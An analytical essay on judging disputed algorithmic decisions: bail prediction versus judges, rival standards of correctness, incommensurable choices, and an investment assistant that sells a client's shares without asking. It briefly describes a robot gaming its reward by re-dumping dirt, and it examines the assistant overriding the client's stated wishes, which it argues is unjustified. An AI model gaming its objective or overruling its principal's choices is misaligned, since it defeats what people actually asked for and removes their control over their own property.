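Courts' records of bail decisions have the same gap. A judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial based on what the judge expects the defendant to do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including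 violent crime, and the policies could also reduce racial disparities. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), the outcome the algorithm predicted in New York City was failure to appear in court.

These figures are hard to establish because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants:

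| | Released | Missed their court date |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 800 | 150 |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Lenient judge, after the algorithm jails 100 more | 800 | 120 |

In the last row, the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the people the lenient judge released. These people were free, so we know from the records that 60 of them missed their court date. The algorithm therefore does better than the strict judge while jailing the same number. But the comparison can't show whether the lenient judge was right to jail the first 100 people. *Man and machine* (2026) explains that, for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, the researchers ran simulations under different assumptions about what judges know that isn't in the data.

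Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. They may care most about violent crime or racial inequality, so it matters that the simulated gains extended to both. One reason to study bail instead of sentencing, according to *Man and machine*, is that judges also consider retribution and deterrence when sentencing. But even in bail cases, a judge might hesitate to jail a single parent, whatever the risk.

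How strict a judge is depends partly on the judge's aims. A judge who thinks a missed court date is four times as bad as jailing someone until trial should jail anyone with more than a 25% chance of missing court. A judge who thinks it only twice as bad should set the limit at 50%. Court records can't show which of them is right, just as tossing the coin many times can't show how much a player should mind losing $100. By comparing a judge with an algorithm that jails the same number of people, researchers can test which predicts better without deciding how strict to be.

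### Telling a wrong prediction from a different aim

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out when a judge's decisions reveal a mistaken prediction, and finds that they never do without further assumptions. If every fact about a defendant may matter to the judge for its own sake, or if jailed defendants might have done anything had they been released, then any pattern of decisions is rational under some set of aims and private information. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about behaviour in general.

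Researchers therefore have to assume that some facts matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. A judge might treat defendants of different races differently out of prejudice, but care about past missed court dates only because they help predict future ones. Researchers also need an upper limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which they can get from the cases of more lenient judges.

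Suppose a strict judge releases 80% of defendants with good records, and 10% of those released miss court. A lenient judge releases 95% of similar defendants, and 12% of those released miss court. Out of every 100 such defendants, 11.4 of the 95 released by the lenient judge would miss court. If the other 5 would also miss court, the total would be 16.4, so that is the most there could be. The strict judge releases 80 of every 100, and 8 of them miss court. That leaves at most 8.4 who would have missed court among the 20 the strict judge jails, or 42%.

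Now suppose the same judge also releases some defendants of the same race with bad records, and half of them miss court. A judge with accurate beliefs would jail people above some risk limit and release people below it, so the released group could not be riskier on average than the jailed group. But this judge released people with a 50% risk and jailed people with a risk of at most 42%. The judge's strictness can't explain this. Neither can something the judge noticed in the courtroom, because a judge who used that information well would still apply the same limit.

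With this kind of test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, since judges who pass may also make mistakes that the test can't detect. In the 2022 draft, Rambachan traces the mistakes to judges who respond too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. Rambachan also argues there that, because Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, their conclusions about judges' decision-making require the assumption that all judges have the same aims and equally good private information.

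His test depends on the assumption about which facts matter only as evidence. If a judge releases people with bad records because jail would interrupt their drug treatment, the test counts a difference in aims as a mistake. This objection is serious because defendants' records often correlate with illness and poverty.

The draft also estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced judges, using a score that combines the share of released defendants who missed court with the share of defendants jailed. Replacing judges only where they make mistakes about very high or very low risks did at least as well as leaving them in charge, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing them entirely could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight each share got. This is a reason to correct only the choices that evidence shows to be mistaken.

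Recent research has not removed the need for such assumptions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examines whether simple rules can capture judges' bail decisions and whether judges apply those rules consistently over time. It cites a British study by Dhami and Ayton, who found that judges relied on a few facts in a fixed order. *Man and machine* notes that intuitive rules can cause forecasting errors but also be surprisingly accurate. Finding that a judge follows a simple rule, or that an algorithm doesn't, therefore does not show which of them is wrong.

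### Standards that do not rest on human judgement

Court records can show that a prediction was wrong, but someone still has to decide how bad a missed court date is. So far, people have made that decision. If there is a standard that doesn't depend on what people think, a machine could be right even when everyone disagrees with it after careful thought.

The most precise candidate is the machine's own objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximise. KataGo's objective is to win, so losing the ring of stones was an error, whatever a human would have played. The weakness of this standard is that the objective may itself be wrong. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes a robot that is rewarded each time a dirty floor becomes clean. It can get more reward by dumping the dirt back and cleaning it up again than by cleaning once. The robot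 would be doing very well by its own objective, and so would a machine designed to lose the player's money.

A defender could reply that an advanced machine might one day have aims that matter in their own right, as a person's do. That could be a reason to let the machine gamble with its own money, but not with the player's.

Rules of rationality that apply to any agent, such as the axioms of expected utility theory, are less arbitrary. They don't depend on human psychology, so they can rule out the same bad combination of bets for a person or a machine. But the rules that are hardest to dispute allow most aims, so they permit either choice in the running gamble. Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, argue that reason also restricts what an agent may aim at. If they are right, rationality could settle more, but their claim is much more controversial than a ban on dominated choices.

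On an impartial view of moral value, some outcomes are better than others regardless of who is pursuing them, and everyone's interests count equally. The strongest argument for a moral standard independent of opinion is that whole societies have been wrong. Many once accepted slavery, and an automated decision that rejected it would have been right even though most people disagreed.

In the running gamble, an impartial standard has to count the host as well as the player. The bet only moves money between them, and the host loses $25 on average. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, and each of them has $1,000. Accepting raises the player's well-being by about 0.017 on average and lowers the host's by about 0.034, so an impartial machine would refuse. If the host has $1 million, the host's well-being falls by only about 0.000025 on average, and the machine would accept. Under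 the same assumption, a machine that serves only the player would accept in both cases.

It is hard to know what impartial value requires. If a machine recommends a policy on moral grounds and every thoughtful person rejects it, the recommendation could be an insight like move 37 or a blunder like the lost ring of stones. In Go, further games can help people tell which it is, but morality has no equivalent of winning. A defender can point out that people have corrected moral errors by argument, for example when they could find no difference between groups that justified unequal treatment. But a machine would then have to offer reasons that people could assess, so human judgement would still be part of the evidence, even if it isn't what makes the answer right.

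Thoma starts from the premise that artificial agents should serve human ends. People hope these agents will decide as well as a typical person or better, but she says the standard for "better" is still human judgement. She limits her argument to machines that can't be morally responsible themselves. Their lack of responsibility is a good reason to accept the premise, because a person has to answer for what they do, and it is hard to hold people responsible for pursuing ends that no person has chosen.

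But human ends need not be about humans. Thoma's example is wildlife preservation. Suppose the manager of a nature reserve wants as many species as possible to survive, but would spend the budget on a popular eagle. A machine's recommendation to save three obscure frog species instead may serve that aim better than the manager's own choice. If the aim is to attract visitors, the same recommendation may be an error. Thoma's premise therefore allows a machine's recommendation to differ from human choices, and even to put animals ahead of people's convenience, as long as some human end supports it.

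The main objection is that human ends can be cruel. A machine that makes its owner more efficient at tormenting animals serves a human end, but that doesn't make its choices good. Thoma's premise is about what people want from machines, so it can't show that what they want is right. The premise is more convincing for the running gamble, where the player bears the loss and refusing harms nobody.

### Choices with no single right answer

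All these standards might still fail to pick one option, because some choices may have no single right answer. Goodman takes this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Her example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only the taste matters. Someone who has tried both may find neither tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but they may still not prefer it to the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, any improvement to the pie should have made it the better choice. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, makes the same argument about choosing between working as an accountant and as a musician. Another $500 a year for the accountant doesn't necessarily make accounting the better choice,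 so the two jobs weren't equally good before the raise.

Goodman concludes that such choices set a limit on artificial intelligence. Machine learning needs an objective that gives each result a number, and one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. A machine that scores the two jobs will therefore report a winner or a tie, though neither is correct. More data wouldn't help, because on Chang's view a person facing such a choice can create a new reason by committing to one option, and the preference the machine is meant to learn may not exist until then.

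One objection is that the person may simply not know which option is better. Suppose the pie's true score is between 6 and 8, the sorbet's is 7, and cream adds half a point. The person can be sure that cream improves the pie and still be unsure whether the pie with cream beats the sorbet. Chang replies that people have authority over how things taste to them. That seems right about whether something tastes good, but people can be unsure about close comparisons, even between their own experiences.

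Goodman's conclusion about machines is also too strong. A designer can give a machine a range of scores instead of one. Suppose a player's attitudes fit any loss weight (λ) between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing about the player makes one value more correct than another. The gamble in the running example then scores anywhere from +15 to −20, so the machine can report that neither choice is better and leave the choice to the player. If Chang is right, though, the machine can't make the player's commitment for them.

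Kozlovski accepts that a programmer could easily write an algorithm to pick one of the jobs, but he objects that people who let it pick would give up the chance to decide what kind of person to be. This is a strong reason against delegating a choice of career, but a weak one against letting a machine choose dessert. Someone who makes a considered commitment to follow the machine's choice has also still exercised some control.

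Goodman applies the argument to fairness as well, and bail shows the problem. Suppose an algorithm labels people high-risk or low-risk, and in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk and 10% of those labelled low-risk would miss court:

| | Labelled high-risk | Labelled low-risk | Share of people who would attend court but get the high-risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 64% |
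| Group B | 20 | 80 | 10% |

The labels are equally accurate for both groups in that each label means the same risk in either group. But if judges jail everyone with the high-risk label, they will jail 64% of the people in group A who would have come to court, and only 10% of those in group B. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and others that such conditions of fairness generally can't all hold at once. He thinks the competing definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

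The proof shows only that designers must give up something, and one definition could still be better than another for a particular purpose. A court that jails people might have more reason to protect those who would have returned than a clinic that uses risk labels to offer free check-ups. If no reason favors one definition over the other, choosing either is not an error, though people could still object that the machine, or the company that built it, had no right to choose for them.

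## How can a disputed decision be checked in practice?

Nora bought 100 shares in a company at $100 each. The price has fallen to $70, so her shares are worth $7,000, which is $3,000 less than she paid. Her automated investment assistant sells them and puts the money into government bonds that pay 3% over the next year. Nora objects because she would have kept the shares until the price got back to $100, as many investors would.

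The assistant estimates that in a year the shares are equally likely to be at $100 or at $40:

| | If the price recovers (50%) | If it falls further (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares | $10,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Sell and buy bonds | $7,210 | $7,210 | $7,210 |

Selling leaves Nora $210 better off on average. To find out whether the sale was an error, an investigator should start with the checks that depend least on anyone's values, because finding a factual mistake may settle the dispute without an argument about what Nora ought to want.

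### The facts and the odds

The investigator first confirms the price, the fees and the tax. If selling costs Nora $250, for example, the average advantage is gone.

The 50% estimate is harder to check. If the chance of recovery is p, keeping the shares leaves Nora with an average of $4,000 + $6,000p, which is more than $7,210 when p is above 53.5%. So if the assistant's estimate is even slightly too low, selling could be the worse choice on average.

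The outcome for this one company can't reveal such an error. If the price returns to $100, Nora will feel that she was right, but the assistant had given that a 50% chance. The investigator has to take all the holdings that the assistant gave a 50% chance of recovery and count how many recovered. If the estimate should have been 80%, a few dozen cases are enough to show that it was wrong. Telling 50% from 53.5% takes about 800 independent cases, and more in practice, because share prices tend to rise and fall together. The check will therefore rarely settle a dispute that depends on such a small difference.

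Nora's forecast needs the same scrutiny. If she thinks the price has to recover because it has fallen so far, the investigator can test that belief against the history of similar shares. If she accepts the assistant's odds and still wants to keep the shares, she and the assistant disagree about something other than the odds.

### Dominated choices

Keeping the shares isn't a dominated choice, because only keeping them offers a chance of $10,000. But given the assistant's odds, selling has a higher average payoff and no risk, so Nora can't defend keeping the shares as the cautious option, and an expected utility maximiser would keep them only if they liked risk.

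Checking for dominance would settle a different dispute. Suppose Nora had $7,000 in a fund that charges 0.9% a year, and the assistant moved it to a fund that holds the same investments and charges 0.1%. She would save about $56 a year. Unless switching had some other drawback, her preference for the old fund would be a mistake whatever her attitude to risk.

The investigator should also check that the assistant hasn't picked a dominated option itself. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) is mostly optimistic about "choice engines", tools that recommend options after people give some information about themselves. But he warns that a self-serving one could enrol employees in retirement plans with high fees, or in dominated plans.

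### The same options as gains and as losses

People who are readier to sell shares that have gained than shares that have lost show what economists call the disposition effect. Prospect theory can explain it. The table scores Nora's options with Tversky and Kahneman's values and undistorted odds, first measuring from the $10,000 she paid and then from the $7,000 she has now:

| Reference point | Sell | Keep | Preferred option |
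|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,423 | −2,377 | Keep |
| $7,000 | +111 | −717 | Sell |

In the first row, loss aversion (λ) multiplies both scores equally, so it can't explain the preference for keeping. The preference arises because people become less sensitive to each additional dollar lost as losses grow. A loss of $6,000 is 2.15 times as large as a loss of $2,790, but counts only 1.96 times as much.

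To test Nora for this, the investigator can ask whether she would buy the shares today if she had $7,000 in cash. If she wouldn't, but still wants to keep the ones she has, the price she paid is probably influencing her. The other likely explanations are tax and trading costs. Her answers can show that her preference depends on how the choice is described, but not which answer she should stand by.

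The investigator should run the same test on the assistant by changing the recorded purchase price from $100 to $50 and running it again. Apart from tax, this changes nothing about Nora's prospects, so if the assistant now keeps the shares, it has the same flaw.

Some evidence suggests that automated advice reduces the disposition effect. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) examines a tool that a brokerage firm in India introduced in 2015. The tool calculated a better portfolio from a client's holdings and let the client make all the trades with one click. The paper measures the disposition effect as the percentage of winning stocks that a client sells minus the percentage of losing stocks. A client with ten winning and ten losing stocks who sells three winners and two losers has a gap of 10 percentage points. The average gap was about 2 points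 before clients used the tool and about 0.6 points smaller afterwards, a drop of roughly 30%.

Clients who try a new tool may be changing their habits anyway, so the researchers looked at days when the firm's advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients the advisers tried to reach on the same day but missed. The disposition effect fell more among those who used the tool. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but clients who agreed to use the tool may still differ from those who didn't pick up. The effect could also have fallen just because clients made the trades the tool recommended, which shouldn't reflect the bias.

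The disposition effect fell whether clients had held few stocks or many, but only those who had held few earned better returns. Clients with more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees. So an assistant that makes Nora less biased doesn't necessarily make her better off. The tool also left the final decision to the client, so the study can't show how clients fare when an assistant sells without asking.

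### What the money is for

Whether Nora should sell her shares depends on what she needs the money for, even when the odds are the same. If she needs $6,000 in a year for tuition fees, selling is right because it guarantees that she can pay, while keeping the shares gives her an even chance of falling short. But if she needs $10,000 for a deposit on a flat and anything less is useless to her, selling is wrong because it rules out the deposit, which she has an even chance of affording if she keeps the shares.

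Financial regulation requires advisers to make this kind of check. Advice has to be suitable, meaning it must fit the client's goals, circumstances and attitude to risk. MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on investment services, requires advisers to ask about both risk tolerance, which is how much risk a client is willing to take, and capacity for loss, which is how much they can afford to lose. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Automated investment managers, or robo-advisers, have a similar duty to their clients under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940.

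If Nora enjoys a gamble but can't pay her tuition without the $6,000, she has a high risk tolerance but a low risk capacity. An assistant that considers only her tolerance may keep the shares, and she may have to leave her course if their price falls.

Language models seem prone to this error. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that the models base investment advice almost entirely on the client's stated willingness to take risk and largely neglect the client's capacity to take it. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), however, finds that GPT, Gemini and Llama adjust to a client's age, wealth and experience, though by different amounts.

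A client's stated risk tolerance is also less reliable than it looks. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take. Between the two surveys, 41% changed their answer. The researchers then gave seven current language models the details of 800 of these households, once with each answer. Changing the answer moved the share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers sent the same details twice, the share moved by at most 4.2 points.

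Some people's attitudes had really changed, since the financial crisis came between the two surveys. But in a separate study with no crisis, about a third of people moved by at least two points on a ten-point scale within six months. Bakshi and colleagues calculate how much weight an answer deserves if all such changes are noise. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and income predicted 21% of the variation in people's answers. The weight is then

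(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If people in Nora's circumstances give an average answer of 2 and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. Giving each answer this one-third weight would shrink the swings in advice to between a third and a half of their current size, or slightly less.

This correction works well on average, but it moves everyone toward the typical answer for people like them, including those who meant what they said. When the researchers added a warning that the answers were unreliable, the share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who said they were unwilling to take any risk. That would be a serious error for a client who really can't bear to lose money.

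### Filtering out a bias or overruling a wish

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models a related problem mathematically. A client's attitude to risk changes over time for real reasons, such as a new job. The client also overreacts to the market, sounding too bold after good months and too cautious after bad ones. If the robo-adviser asks about risk often, it picks up these overreactions, but if it seldom asks, it misses the real changes.

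The best interval depends on how quickly each kind of change happens. In Capponi and colleagues' illustrations, the client's personal attitude shifts about once every 20 months, and their approximate formula gives a best interval of about four months. Asking every month or only once a year raises the average mismatch by nearly half. Some firms already discourage frequent changes. Wealthfront, for instance, allowed one change of risk score a month and suggested that clients who tried to make more than three a year find another manager.

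The model also covers a harder case. Investors tend to become more cautious in recessions, when the expected reward for taking risk is higher. Capponi and colleagues simulated ten years of investing for a client with 60% of their money in stocks during normal times, and varied what the robo-adviser did in recessions:

| Share in stocks during recessions | Average total return | Loss in the worst 1% of runs |
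|---|---|---|
| 42%, as a cautious client might want | 74.0% | At least 11.7% |
| 60%, unchanged | 88.1% | At least 11.8% |
| 78%, against the client's wishes | 103.6% | At least 13.4% |

They recommend the middle course because cutting the share in stocks worsens the balance of return and risk more than raising the share improves it, and because it is hard to tell in practice when a recession has begun. The figures also depend on assumed average returns of 13.7% a year in recessions and 8.1% in normal times.

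The simulation doesn't show that the cautious client is mistaken. In the model, overreacting to recent returns is a bias, but extra caution during a recession is part of the client's actual attitude to risk. A robo-adviser that ignores this caution overrules a real preference in order to earn more money. The client may still want that on reflection, but someone has to ask them. A client who might lose their job in a recession also has a lower capacity for loss, which is a good reason to want fewer stocks.

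### Whether the client agrees once it is explained

The assistant could tell Nora that selling leaves her $210 better off on average and removes the risk of ending up with $4,000, but also gives up an even chance of getting her $10,000 back. If she then approves of the sale, her complaint is resolved. If she still objects, understands the odds and has no conflicting aim, the company can no longer claim to be doing what she wants.

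If the investigator waits a year to have this conversation, Nora will know whether the price recovered, and outcome bias may affect her answer. Capponi and colleagues cite research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser after seeing both make the same mistake. Nora's anger after a bad result is therefore weak evidence that she would have rejected the sale beforehand.

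One clarifying question can be enough to clear up a misunderstanding. In another test by Bakshi and colleagues, the model could ask the client one before giving advice. When the client corrected an answer that didn't reflect their real attitude, the swing in advice fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9 on average. When the client confirmed that their attitude had changed, the advice still changed with it. Asking avoids the main fault of the statistical correction, which treats a real change of mind as noise. But the researchers scripted the clients' replies, and real clients may be less sure of what they meant.

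Nora may also agree too readily, for instance because the assistant mentions the $210 before the lost chance of recovery. As with the coin toss, the investigator can reverse the order, ask again and see whether she still approves.

### When the client cannot answer

Suppose Nora is unconscious after an accident, and the assistant has to manage her savings. Medicine has two standards for such cases. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what is best for the patient, and the patient's known wishes are one consideration among several. The assistant should probably keep the shares under the first standard, but it has a good case for selling them under the second, particularly if Nora will need money for her care.

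Substituted judgement respects the patient more, but only if the person deciding knows what the patient would have wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who decide for patients get the patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases. In Singapore, doctors deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests, but they don't have to follow the patient's advance care plan or the person the patient appointed.

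Sim and colleagues tested whether an AI system could represent patients better. In four workshops, 15 people trained a GPT-4o agent to decide whether doctors should try to restart their hearts. The agent decided for five imagined situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. Participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time.

This doesn't show that the agent is better than a relative. The participants had just told the agent what they wanted, while a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. A simple rule, such as attempting resuscitation only when recovery is likely, might also have matched many of their choices. Participants disagreed about how much power to give the agent. Some wanted it only to help them think, some wanted it to defend their wishes in discussions with family and doctors, and others would let it decide if a human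 signed off.

With substituted judgement, it can also be unclear which choice to copy. If Nora would have kept the shares when thinking about the $10,000 she paid, but sold them when thinking about the $7,000 she had left, there are two answers to what she would have chosen. The assistant then has a reason to fall back on her best interests, unless she left a clear instruction never to sell those shares.

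### All the clients at once

A company usually has to judge a rule, not just one sale. Suppose 1,000 clients each own 100 of these shares, and the assistant sells for all of them. For 900 clients, selling is worth $210 on average. The other 100 need $10,000 for a deposit, so a recovery would be worth an extra $3,000 to each of them. Selling removes a 50% chance of that extra value, so it costs each of them $1,290 on average (half of $3,000, minus $210). The rule's total benefit across all clients is still $60,000 on average. If the assistant asks each client first and sells only for the 900, the benefit rises to $189,000, minus the cost of asking.

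Sunstein gives examples of averages that hide such differences. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can persuade people to drink less, but they may have much less effect on people with poor self-control, whom they are meant to help. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 not to see the warnings. He therefore favours tools that treat people individually and leave them free to choose. The advice that Bakshi and colleagues studied also varied across clients, most of all among those under 40.

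The investigator should also ask whether the forecast still holds when the assistant acts for all 1,000 clients. They own the same shares, so if the price recovers, every one of them misses out on $2,790. The sales may also push the price down. If the assistant gets $67 a share instead of $70, each client ends the year with $6,901, less than the $7,000 they could expect on average from keeping the shares. Selling is then a mistake for the group, even though it would have been sensible for Nora alone.

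### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the checks don't settle the dispute, and the outcome then depends on who has to prove their case. The company could argue that Nora should have to justify keeping the shares, because research shows that people hold on to losing investments out of bias. Nora could argue that the company should have to justify the sale, because it sold her shares without asking.

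Persad's 2014 article *When, and How, Should Cognitive Bias Matter to Law?* gives a reason to reject the company's argument in this form. He criticises legal scholars who find that a bias influences a rule and conclude that the rule should be abolished. In psychology, a "bias" or "error" is often just a difference between what people do and what a model predicts. To call that difference a mistake, a critic also has to show that people ought to follow the model.

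People tend to value things more once they own them, and some scholars treat this as an error. Persad replies that property can become part of a person's sense of who they are, which could justify protecting what people already have. One American judge cited the tendency as a reason for courts to be wary of temporary orders that disturb the status quo. Similarly, courts are stricter with trustees and others who manage property for someone else than with the parties to an ordinary contract. One scholar attributed this partly to cognitive error, but Persad thinks the courts may reasonably believe that breaking such a trust is a special wrong.

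Persad doesn't defend every bias. People become more confident in a claim when they hear it repeated, but he knows of no reasonable view on which repetition alone should make a prosecutor more likely to bring charges. He also doesn't think a rule is right just because a bias supports it, so each case needs its own argument.

Suppose legislators required assistants to ask the owner before selling property at a loss, and supported the law because they hated losses themselves. The law could still be good, since people have an interest in controlling their own property. But that interest would also support asking before selling at a gain, so defenders of a law that covered only losses would need a further reason.

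It seems fair to make the company prove the facts, because it made the forecast and keeps the records. If it then shows that the client's choice is dominated, the client should have to explain what the company has overlooked. If the company shows only that Nora's answer depends on how the choice is described, the assistant has a reason to ask her again but no right to assume that she would rather sell.

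The company should also have to provide stronger evidence when it interferes more. Sunstein distinguishes between choice engines that offer a menu, those that add obstacles such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message, and those that forbid an option. The company needs only modest evidence to warn Nora that most of her reasons for keeping the shares are unsound, but much more to sell them against her stated wishes. An average gain of $210 that depends on a forecast being within 3.5 percentage points of the truth isn't enough to justify the sale.

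The main objection to putting the burden on the company is that this favours inaction, which can also be harmful. If a price is collapsing while Nora is asleep, waiting for her approval may lose her thousands of dollars. She can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to sales under certain conditions. It also matters whether a decision can be undone. Nora can buy her shares back the next morning for the current price and a fee, so a mistaken sale will often cost her little if she learns of it quickly. A patient can't reverse a decision to withhold resuscitation, so an agent should need much stronger evidence of what the patient wanted before making one.
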